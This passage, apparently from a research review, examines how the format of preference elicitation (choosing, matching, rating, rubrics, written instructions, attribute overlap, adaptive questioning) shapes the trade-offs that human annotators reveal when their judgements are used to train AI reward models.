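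Dropping everyone who never traded or who contradicted themselves at least once left 545 of the 2,197 respondents. The estimate was then 37 kroner, nearly the same as the original figure. Hess and colleagues call the similarity a coincidence.

They thought the Danish evidence favoured removal, partly because the model fitted the remaining answers better. That is weak support, since a model will usually fit better after an analyst discards the answers it fits worst. The people who always chose the cheapest trip may have cared little about saving time. If so, the estimate rose to 56 kroner because people with low valuations were removed, and removing every annotator who never accepted an error would similarly shift the estimated value of accuracy.

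Some people may answer consistently as a protest rather than by comparing the options. In an Australian survey about road pricing, 41% of commuters always chose the route with the lowest toll. Hess and colleagues suggest that people who oppose tolls may reject them in every question to influence policy. Deleting their answers would discard a sincere opinion about the policy, but keeping them would exaggerate how much they dislike individual tolls. An annotator who wants AI companies to be more careful could likewise choose the more cautious answer every time.

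Deleting a person's answers is easier to defend when there is separate evidence that the answers carry no information, such as three very different scores for the same greeting. A lexicographic pattern, in which someone always chooses the option that is best on their top priority, isn't evidence of that kind. Before removing anyone for it, a developer could offer them a larger gain on other criteria or ask whether they accept the rule of putting that priority first every time.

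### Should people be willing to trade?

Even if an annotator turns down every offer, reads the rule their choices imply and stands by it, a developer still has to decide whether an AI system should follow that rule.

Many people have protected values, which they refuse to exchange for other goods. If asked how much faster an assistant would have to be to justify revealing a stranger's medical records, they may reject the question instead of naming a figure. Some rights similarly forbid doing something to a person, no matter how much others would gain. Spash (1998), in *Investigating individual motives for environmental action*, examines lexicographic preferences about the environment together with people's beliefs and attitudes. He says that governments came to treat citizens as consumers who will choose rationally once they have the facts, and that environmental surveys have cast doubt on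 this assumption. If people answer as citizens with obligations, researchers may learn more from their refusal to trade than from their other answers.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to treating values as preferences that a system should satisfy, partly because some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. They propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. On this view, a medical assistant's role would require it to keep records private, however many picks a developer collected in favour of disclosure.

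Incommensurability doesn't support a lexicographic rule, because such a rule puts values in a fixed order (honesty might always come before kindness, for example) and incommensurable values have none. Suppose an annotator can't say whether a blunt answer or a gentle one is better. If the two were exactly equal, correcting a small typing mistake in the blunt answer would make it better. If the annotator still can't decide after the correction, the answers are neither equal nor ranked. A task that forces a choice hides this, and the annotator may pick differently next time. A consistency filter would then treat a considered inability to rank the answers like a careless response.

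The main argument against strict priorities is that they let a trivial gain on the top priority outweigh any loss on everything else. An annotator who puts avoiding errors first has to reject a complete and clear answer that misspells someone's middle name if the alternative is an accurate fragment. The problem is worse for a system that must act on the chance of an error. Two answers will hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so coverage would almost never break a tie. Because almost every extra sentence adds a little risk, the rule, taken literally, favours saying as little as possible.

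Defenders of rights can reply that respecting a right doesn't require making the risk of violating it as small as possible. A duty to keep a medical record private rules out disclosing it, but it doesn't require an assistant to avoid every topic that could conceivably lead to a disclosure. Such a duty is closer to screening than to a lexicographic rule.

A threshold gives each side much of what it wants. A system might reject any answer whose chance of giving a dangerous dose exceeds one in a million, then weigh coverage against length and style among the answers that pass. Killi and colleagues point to a study of travel choices in which a model with thresholds gave more accurate estimates than models that assumed people make trade-offs at every level. The objection about trivial gains still applies at the cut-off, because a risk slightly above one in a million rules out an answer however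 good it is, while a risk slightly below it doesn't count against the answer at all. A penalty that rises steeply near the limit would soften this, but it would also let a large enough benefit outweigh a breach, which someone with a protected value refuses to accept.

Someone also has to set the limit, and a lower limit excludes more answers that would have been useful. Annotators' choices can help locate it if some pairs stay within the limit and others include an answer that exceeds it. An annotator who tolerates at most one minor error should weigh coverage against accuracy when choosing between an answer with no errors and an answer with one, but reject any answer with two. An annotator following a strict lexicographic rule would refuse to give up accuracy for coverage in the first pair as well. The same annotator may tolerate no wrong doses but not care about a misspelt name, so a task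 that counts all errors together would miss the limit.

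## Does it matter whether people choose, match, rate or describe?

People weigh the same attributes differently depending on whether they choose an option, adjust one option to match another, rate each option or describe what they want. The limits annotators state when asked may therefore differ from the limits their choices imply. Most of the evidence comes from questions about public policy, medical care and gambles, though some concerns AI answers.

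### Choosing and matching

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) told participants that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel, and described two safety programmes. The first would cut deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million, while the second would cut them to 570 and cost $12 million. When participants had to choose, about 67% took the first programme.

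Other participants did a matching task. They saw the same programmes with one figure missing, such as the cost of the first, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million would prefer the second programme if the first cost $55 million. Only about 4% of participants gave answers that implied a preference for the first programme.

The first programme saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. Most people who chose seemed to value a life at more than that, and nearly everyone who matched seemed to value it at less. No single value per life fits both results, and random noise alone wouldn't put the two majorities on opposite sides of $614,000. This difference is the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute gets more weight when people choose than when they match.

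Psychologists disagree about what causes the prominence effect. One possibility is that people want a decision they can defend. "It saves more lives" is a complete justification, while a person who picks the cheaper programme has to explain why 70 lives weren't worth the money. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, suggest that the need to justify a decision is stronger when people choose than when they put a value on something.

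Another possible explanation, called strategy compatibility, is that different tasks prompt different kinds of reasoning. To choose, people only need to decide which option is better, and they can do that by comparing the options on the most important attribute. Matching requires them to give a number, which is hard to do without considering how much of one attribute makes up for the other. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people also favoured the option that was better on the top attribute when they judged how strongly they preferred one option to the other. Anthropic used an eight-point scale to collect this kind of judgement for its early Claude models. These ratings record more information than a simple choice, but they may favour the top attribute in the same way.

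A third account, in *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences*, is that people give the prominent attribute more weight when they are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal. Saying how much better one answer is than another still involves telling them apart, so this account fits the result for strength of preference well. It also implies that rewording a choice question might change the weights.

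Persson and colleagues tested whether people's choices would depart from their own matches. They asked 1,217 Swedish adults to imagine about 1,000 cancer patients who would die within a year without treatment. One treatment cost 1,000,000 kronor per patient, and 1% of patients would die from it. The other was identical but killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments, with the safe one priced at the cost they had given. Of those who had given a usable cost, 90% chose the safe treatment. In a second scenario, with a 2% risk of paralysis, 94% did. Among specialists in health-care priority setting, the figures were 81% and 86%.

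These percentages may not be contradictory. Someone who finds two options equally good still has to pick one, and it is consistent to break the tie on the more important attribute. Persson and colleagues accept that their design shows how many people lean towards safety, but not how strongly. They suggest asking how much more the safe treatment would have to cost before a person switched. The traffic problem is better evidence on this point because its participants weren't choosing between options they had already called equal.

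Even harmless tie-breaking causes problems for AI training. In similar hypothetical dilemmas about patients, 88% to 95% of participants valued women and men equally in matching tasks, yet over 80% helped the women when they had to choose. In a Bradley-Terry model, an 80% majority corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 points. The model would therefore learn a clear preference for treating women, even though nearly all the participants had said they had none.

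### A matching question about two answers

A developer could ask annotators the same kind of question. Answer A has no errors, covers two parts of the user's question and takes one minute to read. Answer B has one error and takes three minutes to read. How many parts would B have to cover to be as good as A?

The annotator from the first example counts one error as two parts and two extra minutes as one part. Asked how many parts B must cover to be as good as A, this annotator answers five: two to equal A's coverage, two to make up for the error and one to make up for the longer read. B covers six, so the developer would infer that the annotator prefers B. Now suppose that an error counts for twice as much when the same annotator chooses between A and B. B then needs five more parts than A but has only four more, so the annotator picks A. A reward model trained on that choice learns that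 an error counts as more than three parts, while the matching answer put it at two.

Matching can also reveal a willingness to trade that choices between the available options would miss. The annotator who wanted B to cover seven more parts than A would answer nine. On a six-part question, this person always picks A, as would someone with a strict rule, but only someone willing to trade would answer nine.

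An annotator who will never trade away their top priority can't give a number that makes two options equally good, and a matching task should let them say so. Otherwise they may make up a number or refuse the task. In the cancer scenario, 557 of the 1,217 participants gave the safe treatment a cost no higher than that of the treatment that killed 1% of patients. These answers can't be true matches, because the safe treatment would be both safer and no more expensive. Persson and colleagues think most of them were protests, and excluded them under a rule set in advance. This removed 46% of the sample, possibly including many of the people least willing to put a price on a life.

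Matching also has its own bias. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, describes scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when answering in the units that describe it. In one experiment, participants predicted the 1987 market value of twelve companies, either in dollars or as a rank, from their 1986 market value in dollars and their rank by profits. Those who predicted in dollars gave the 1986 value twice as much weight as those who predicted a rank.

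Scale compatibility can reverse a preference. In a study that Tversky reports, 71% of people chose an 8 in 9 chance of $4 over a 1 in 9 chance of $40. But when people named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble, 67% priced the $40 gamble higher. Naming a price in dollars drew attention to the $40. When Tversky, Slovic and Dale Griffin replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the frequency of reversals fell by nearly half.

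Participants in the cancer scenario answered in money, as did people who filled in a programme's cost in the traffic problem. Matching may therefore have exaggerated how much they cared about cost and made their choices look more lopsided than they were. Persson and colleagues can't rule this out but think it unlikely, partly because earlier work by Slovic found the pattern without this bias in matching, and partly because their specialists had experience of both tasks. The specialists did show a smaller effect than the public, but it was still large.

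Developers can guard against scale compatibility by asking the question in both directions. Suppose an annotator comparing two equally long answers would, on reflection, trade two parts for one error, but gives 50% more weight to whichever attribute the reply is in.

| Question | Reply without the bias | Reply with the bias | Implied cost of one error, with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many parts must an answer with one error cover to equal a clean one that covers two? | 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 parts |
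| How many errors could an answer with six parts contain before it was no better than that clean one? | 2 | 1.3 | 3 parts |

The two replies put the cost of an error at 1.3 and 3 parts, and the considered figure of two lies between them. A wide gap would warn a developer not to rely on either reply alone. (The 50% is invented, and real annotators would also answer in whole numbers.)

Matching is harder with real answers than with a table of attributes, because the annotator has to imagine a version of answer B that covers five parts. A developer could write several versions, but changing the coverage also tends to change the length and sometimes the clarity.

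### Scoring one answer at a time

Developers more often collect ratings. An annotator scores one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 7, and the developer compares the scores later. Fischer and Hawkins found that ratings favour the top attribute less than choices do, but more than matches do. If the same holds for AI answers, ratings should give secondary qualities somewhat more weight than choices do.

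An early experiment suggests that the format may matter. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected separate ratings and pairwise judgements of the same Alpaca-7B answers, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. The two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Bansal and colleagues also describe cases in which people gave a higher rating to the answer with more information, but preferred the more accurate answer when they saw the two together.

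The 58% includes ties as well as reversals, so it doesn't show that people reversed their preference more than half the time. If someone gave both answers a 6 and then preferred one of them, that counted as a disagreement. About 80% of the ratings were 5, 6 or 7, and scores spread evenly over three values would tie a third of the time by chance. Ordinary inconsistency accounts for some of the rest. When a fourth annotator judged pairs that three others had already judged, the fourth agreed with the majority only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only the fourth or only the majority called the pair equal. Ratings and picks also disagreed more often when the two answers seemed close in quality.

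Bansal and colleagues also changed how many answers annotators saw at once, along with the response format. Annotators rated each answer alone but saw two together when they compared them. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation, and switching between them can reverse a preference even when the response format stays the same. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary ($27 against $19), but people who saw only one offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20). A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect, but most people need to see another dictionary to know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

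Factual errors in AI answers can be similarly hard to judge when each answer is seen alone. In the pair from PRISM about South Africa's president, someone who reads only "Jacob Zuma" may not notice the error. The contradiction is obvious when that answer appears next to one that names Cyril Ramaphosa. Annotators may therefore favour accuracy in comparisons because they notice more errors, rather than because errors matter more to them when they choose.

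A developer could tell these explanations apart by also having annotators rate the two answers side by side. If those ratings agree with the picks, seeing both answers together caused the difference. If they agree with the ratings of each answer alone, choosing caused it.

The choice of format also affects how good a trained system appears to be. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise judgements, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of several Alpaca answers. People then compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, either by picking the better answer or by rating each one. When people picked, the system built on pairwise judgements improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the one built on ratings by 5.3. When people rated, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. A developer who trains and tests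 in the same format can therefore mistake an effect of the format for progress.

Many researchers prefer comparisons because people agree about them more often. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants judged image captions faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts assessed paintings on five criteria, including an overall one, composition and colouring. Comparing paintings in pairs raised agreement in at least 14 of 15 combinations of criterion and type of painting. The gain was largest for the overall judgement and smallest for colouring.

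Higher agreement is usually a good sign, but the prominence effect could produce some of it. Suppose two annotators both care most about errors, but one would accept an extra error to gain two parts and the other would want four. If choosing makes both give errors more weight, they will agree more often, and their choices will show less of how they differ. This might explain part of the larger gain in agreement on the overall judgement, but it can't easily explain a gain on colouring alone, where there is little to trade off.

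Comparisons look less reliable when the judges are language models. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), comparisons are more likely to bring out biases towards longer answers or a particular position. They can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Separate scores, however, may miss subtle differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored two sets of answers on a ten-point scale. The average scores for the two sets differed by only 0.19 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners when they had to, but on many questions with nearly equal scores the winner changed between runs. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken. Still, any judge, human or model, has to name a winner in a near-tie unless the task has a "no preference" button.

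Ranking several answers can produce the same kind of data as choosing between two. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback, and the feedback from all six ends up as pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairs. If an annotator sorted the answers only by their number of errors, all 36 pairs reflect the same decision about what matters.

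### Scoring each criterion separately

Developers can ask for a score on each criterion instead of an overall score. For HelpSteer2, a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024, annotators rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A more recent approach uses rubrics, which are lists of specific things an answer should or shouldn't do. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, doctors wrote criteria for individual medical conversations and gave each criterion a number of points. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

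Scoring each quality separately makes it harder to take a shortcut, because an annotator who would have stopped after counting the errors also has to look at coverage. Separate scores also capture what people tend to agree on. In the study by Cao and colleagues, raters mostly saw the same differences between answers but often disagreed about which answer was better.

However, the scores don't show how much each criterion matters, so whoever combines them has to decide. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each part covered and takes away two points for each error. A then scores 2 and B scores 4. If the penalty is five points instead, A still scores 2 but B scores 1. With a four-point penalty, they tie. The annotators' judgements are identical in all three cases, so which answer ranks higher depends on the penalty the designer chooses.

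In HealthBench, the doctors who wrote the criteria also set the points, so the weights come from people with relevant knowledge, and anyone who disagrees can see which number to dispute. But a doctor who gives one criterion ten points and another five may only mean that the first is more important, while adding up the points counts it as exactly twice as important. Researchers could test this with a matching question, such as whether missing two five-point criteria is as bad as missing the ten-point one.

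Pass-or-fail criteria create another problem by turning a matter of degree into a cut-off. If a criterion is "covers at least four parts", an answer that covers four gets the same credit as one that covers six, and an answer that covers three gets none. Answers are then screened on coverage, even if none of the people who wrote the rubric would judge them that way.

One set of weights can also misrepresent people who disagree. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimated a preference function for each type of evaluator and measured the error left by the best fit. The error was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.25 for people. The researchers had expected people to be harder to fit because each person has individual preferences, while all of a model's evaluations come from one evaluator. But Llama's error shows that a single evaluator can be nearly as hard to fit as a group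 of people.

Scores on different criteria also tend to influence each other. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated their men on intelligence, physique, leadership and character gave marks that were too similar across these qualities to be believable, a pattern known as the halo effect. An annotator whose top priority is accuracy might likewise mark down an answer with a factual error for coherence and helpfulness as well. When a developer adds up the scores, the error counts three times, and accuracy gets more weight than anyone intended.

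### Describing priorities in words

People can also say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy "the cheapest flight" from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may book a trip with an extremely long layover. Read literally, the instruction is a lexicographic rule that puts price first, but the traveller would probably have paid a little more to avoid the wait.

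Ellis and Huang tested whether people communicate their preferences better through instructions or through choices. They recruited American adults online and analysed 267 of them. Each person chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf in similar problems, with real money at stake. They could look back at their own choices while they wrote. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from different kinds of information:

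| What the model knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to reveal common departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy pairs were not enough, because most people chose the same way when one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average.

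The 73% for AI-written instructions suggests that words can convey about as much information as choices, but that people have trouble finding the right words. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's. People used words like "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as the AI did, while the AI used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as people did. "Choose the highest chance of winning" is easier to write than a rule for trading chances against prizes, so some people may have described a simpler rule than the one they followed, though Ellis and Huang didn't test this directly.

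Instructions worked worst for people whose choices were hardest to summarize. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though the second pair only divides both chances by four. Ellis and Huang tested each person four times for switches of this general kind. Each switch lowered the accuracy of the model's predictions by 4.1 percentage points when it was given the person's instructions, and by 2.6 points when it was given their choices. Someone who switches would have to explain how they feel about certainty as well as money, but their choices already show both.

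Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. People were poor at telling which group they were in. When they had to give the agent either their choices or their instructions, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. GPT-5.4 produced similar overall results, but when choices and instructions favored different options, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the instructions.

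The test favours choices in one respect, because Ellis and Huang scored each method by how well it predicted later choices. If someone took the same shortcut in both rounds, their early choices would predict the later ones. Instructions describing what the person would want on reflection would score worse because they left the shortcut out. The result is therefore good evidence that choices predict later choices, but weaker evidence about which method comes closer to a considered priority. Lotteries also have only a few attributes, all numerical, whereas people who judge AI answers may not know in advance which qualities will matter.

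Asking follow-up questions may help people put such priorities into words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had a language model interview people instead of having them write instructions. The topics included which articles they would like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model asked open questions or made up borderline cases for people to judge. Their replies were often more informative than written instructions or labelled examples. Participants also said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

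Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, went further by using a language model to suggest what people might be overlooking. In one study, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully as it gathered apples near other workers' orchards. In another, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. After a participant had commented on a few examples, the model listed features the participant seemed to be relying on and suggested others. The participant then explained why each feature did or didn't matter. A language model given this conversation predicted participants' judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than one given only their comments on examples.

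A conversation like this lets people reject a rule they were applying without noticing, but it can also give them new ideas about what to consider. Blair and colleagues tested against judgements that participants made after the conversation, so participants might have started using a feature because the model had mentioned it. Part of the improvement could come from the conversation changing people's preferences instead of revealing them. A developer could check for this by collecting some judgements beforehand, or by having different models suggest different features.

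Open questions also bring out wishes that aren't about trade-offs. Researchers analysed 1,500 open-ended responses from PRISM participants in 75 countries and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while every other value came up in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to express unpopular views. Two annotators who both put truthfulness first could therefore pick opposite answers.

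Many participants also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks. A person might want careful, qualified answers in general but a blunt one on request. If this person picks the qualified answer in a single comparison, a reward model can't learn the exception from that choice. To find it, the developer would have to show the same two answers again below a prompt that asks the AI to be blunt.

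## Which options should be shown, and how should they be laid out?

Annotators can reveal a trade-off only if the options contain it, whatever response format the developer chooses. If every error-free answer in a task also covers more of the question, nobody has to choose between accuracy and coverage. If the answers differ in ten ways at once, many people will look for a single difference to decide by. Researchers have tested ways around both problems, mostly with health states, medical treatments and charitable causes. None of the results in this section come from people judging AI answers.

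### How many differences to show

Health surveys typically describe each option by four to six attributes. *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, the plan for an international survey, lists 14 attributes that matter to patients but shows only four in each pair of options. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* describes a similar design, in which respondents compared treatments on five of eight attributes at a time. Above each choice, respondents read a note that the other three attributes were the same for every treatment. Without such a note, respondents may guess at a missing attribute, such as the risk of a stroke.

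Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd*, observe that extra attributes may change how people process the whole choice, though researchers often assume the added information helps people weigh costs against benefits.

Another approach keeps every attribute on the screen but gives both options the same level on some attributes. Choice researchers call this attribute overlap. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested it in a randomised experiment with 3,320 Dutch adults. Each respondent made 21 choices between two imaginary health states, described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each with five levels of severity. All five attributes differed in the plain version, while three were equal in every pair in the overlap version. Some respondents also saw the levels in shades of purple,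 with darker shades for worse levels, or had the differing rows highlighted.

| Version | Quit during the choices | "I could easily choose" (1 to 7) | Consistency compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.7% | 3.9 | – |
| Purple shading only | 9.8% | 4.1 | about the same |
| Overlap only | 9.6% | 4.4 | +33% |
| Overlap and highlighting | 8.2% | 4.2 | +64% |
| Overlap and purple shading | 7.3% | 4.4 | +67% |

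Consistency here means the size of the differences in value relative to the random noise in a fitted random utility model. People who saw no overlap were noticeably less consistent in their first three choices, as if they were still learning the task, while those who saw overlap were at their usual level from the start. Jonker and colleagues found no sign of fatigue in any group, possibly because a few background questions broke up the 21 choices.

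Overlap also changed the weights a little. It reduced the extra emphasis people otherwise put on the first and last attributes in the list.

A related analysis by Jonker and colleagues, *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, estimated that people used an average of two out of five attributes in the plain version, three with either overlap or colour coding, and four with both.

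However, a person can use four attributes without weighing them against each other. Someone who follows a strict lexicographic rule decides every choice by the top attribute when all five differ. When only two differ, and each pair of attributes comes up equally often, the top attribute decides four choices in ten, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. This person now uses four of the five attributes without ever accepting a loss on one for a gain on another. Overlap is valuable because it reveals people's lower priorities, but the rise in attendance doesn't show that more people were willing to trade.

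Overlap also means that a pair with three equal attributes carries information about only the other two, so a researcher may need more pairs. Greater consistency makes up for some of this loss. Jonker and colleagues suspect that fewer ties would better balance information and consistency, though they didn't test how many ties would be best.

### Close calls

An analyst learns little from a pair that everyone answers the same way. In the Bradley-Terry model, for given differences in the attributes, the information a pair provides about the weights is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of picking one of the options. This product is 0.25 when the options are evenly matched and 0.09 when one of them wins 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore prefer closely matched pairs, but people find these the hardest to choose between, which gives them a reason to fall back on one attribute.

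Two options can be close in value and still easy to compare. In a 2024 theory of comparison complexity, the economists Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang proposed that a comparison is harder the more the two options' advantages conflict. Their measure divides the overall difference in value by the sum of the separate differences, regardless of which option each one favours. The result is 1 when one option is better on everything that differs, and 0 when the advantages cancel out exactly.

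Answer A has no errors and covers two of six parts in one minute, while answer B has one error and covers all six parts in three minutes. With the coefficients from the earlier example (−1.0 per error, 0.5 per part and −0.1 per minute), B scores 2.0 higher on coverage, 1.0 lower on errors and 0.2 lower on time. Its overall score is 0.8 higher, and the differences total 3.2, so the measure is 0.25. A third answer has no errors and covers four parts in three minutes, so it scores 1.0 higher than A on coverage and 0.2 lower on time. Its overall score is also 0.8 higher than A's, but the differences total only 1.2, so the measure is 0.67.

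The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the better answer wins 69% of the time in both pairs. Shubatt and Yang predict fewer mistakes in the second pair because most of the conflict has been removed. This would explain why overlap made the Dutch respondents more consistent. It also suggests starting a task with pairs that have little conflict and leaving the difficult ones until people are familiar with the task.

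### Twelve pairs about errors, coverage and reading time

To learn how annotators trade errors against coverage, a developer needs some pairs in which errors are equal and others in which accepting an error brings much more coverage. The design below includes both kinds of pairs for a question with twelve parts.

| Pair | First answer | Second answer | What the second answer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
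| 1 | 0 errors, 4 parts, 1 min | 0 errors, 6 parts, 2 min | 2 parts for 1 more minute |
| 2 | 0 errors, 4 parts, 1 min | 0 errors, 5 parts, 2 min | 1 part for 1 more minute |
| 3 | 1 error, 4 parts, 1 min | 1 error, 5 parts, 4 min | 1 part for 3 more minutes |
| 4 | 1 error, 4 parts, 1 min | 1 error, 5 parts, 5 min | 1 part for 4 more minutes |
| 5 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 1 error, 3 parts, 3 min | 1 part for an error |
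| 6 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 1 error, 5 parts, 3 min | 3 parts for an error |
| 7 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 1 error, 7 parts, 3 min | 5 parts for an error |
| 8 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 1 error, 10 parts, 3 min | 8 parts for an error |
| 9 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 1 error, 12 parts, 3 min | 10 parts for an error |
| 10 | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | 2 errors, 12 parts, 3 min | 10 parts for two errors |
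| 11 | 0 errors, 8 parts, 2 min | 1 error, 6 parts, 4 min | Nothing (an attention check) |
| 12 | 1 error, 7 parts, 3 min | 0 errors, 2 parts, 3 min | Pair 7 again, with the sides swapped |

Annotators should see the pairs in random order, or the rising offers in pairs 5 to 9 will give the purpose away.

The annotator from the first example treats an error as equal to two parts, and a part as equal to two minutes. They choose the fuller answer in pairs 1 and 2 and the shorter one in pairs 3 and 4, so a part is worth between one and three minutes to them. They choose the error-free answer in pair 5 and the one with the error from pair 6 onwards, so an error is worth between one and three parts.

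A second annotator refuses any extra error but weighs coverage against time as the first does. Pairs 1 to 4 can't distinguish the two people, because the weight on errors cancels out when both answers have the same number of errors. If every pair overlapped on the top attribute, the choices would show nothing about what could make up for an error, however many people took part.

Pairs 5 to 9 supply that information. The earlier annotator who wanted seven more parts before accepting B's error and extra reading time will switch by pair 8 at the latest. Someone who still refuses in pair 9 has turned down ten parts for one error. They might put avoiding errors strictly first, or they might accept an error only for many more parts, and a developer would have to ask which. Pair 10 tests for a cut-off. An annotator who accepts one error for three parts but won't accept two for ten probably tolerates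 only one error.

If an annotator answers most pairs only once, a mistake can look like a switch. Giving the same pairs to many annotators reliably shows how the group chooses, but judging any one person requires showing that person the same pairs more than once. Twelve choices is normal for a survey, and each respondent in the diabetes study made that many. But twelve pairs of full-length AI answers means 24 answers to read, which would take much longer than reading 24 rows of figures.

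### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A fixed design includes questions about offers that some people would never consider. An adaptive design can avoid some of these by using each answer to choose the next question. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used this approach to find out what a system for allocating donated hearts should aim for. They asked about the results of whole allocation policies instead of individual patients, because a person who ranks two patients is judging how to allocate hearts and may not have thought about what the allocation should achieve. Each question compared two sets of results on six measures, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients.

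The algorithm assumes that a person gives each measure a weight and that the weights add up to one. At first, any such weights are possible. Each answer rules out those that would have led to the opposite choice. The algorithm then finds a central point among the remaining weights and builds two options that would be equally good at that point, so that either answer rules out a substantial share of the remaining weights. It also picks the trade-off that is still most uncertain. After up to 30 of these questions, a second procedure has people rank sets of candidate options and uses the rankings to eliminate other options without anyone having to look at them.

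The 26 respondents, who came from academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Their average weights were 0.37 for life-years, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list and 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Ten more randomly chosen pairs tested each person's fitted weights, which predicted 76% of the answers exactly. The figure rose to 91% when near misses, where the weights favoured the wrong option by no more than 0.1, counted as correct. For the 13 people who had explained their choices in words, the weights predicted 82% of the answers, while language models that were also given the explanations predicted at most 79%.

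That test favours a weighted sum over those particular language models. It doesn't rule out a simpler rule, since a weighted sum with steep enough weights can reproduce a lexicographic one. The results also exclude people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average. The algorithm makes every question in the first phase as evenly balanced as it can. If balanced questions drive away the people who find trade-offs hardest, the remaining respondents will look more willing to weigh trade-offs than people in general.

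An algorithm like this can go wrong with someone who screens. Suppose it is learning how an annotator weighs errors, coverage and brevity, and the annotator always picks the answer with fewer errors. The algorithm keeps raising its estimate of the weight on errors and offering more coverage in exchange for each extra error. These questions would be useful for someone who makes trade-offs, but this annotator's answers are predictable.

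When the weight on errors reaches 0.97, coverage and brevity share the remaining 0.03. Coverage could get 0.02 and brevity 0.01, which would make coverage twice as important, or the reverse. These two sets of weights are about 0.014 apart, well within the tolerance of 0.05 that Zilberstein and colleagues used, so a procedure with that tolerance can stop before determining which is right. But this annotator makes only one trade-off, between coverage and brevity, and a few pairs with equal errors would have revealed it.

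The "too close to call" button creates another risk. Under the paper's formulas, the two options in the first phase grow more alike as one weight approaches one. A person with a strict priority may eventually see two options that differ only slightly on the measure they care about, and press the button. The algorithm then treats the options as almost equal in value and records an exchange rate that the person never agreed to. A developer can reduce both risks by including some questions that don't depend on earlier answers, such as pairs 1 to 4 and pair 9 above.

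### Rows, columns and colours

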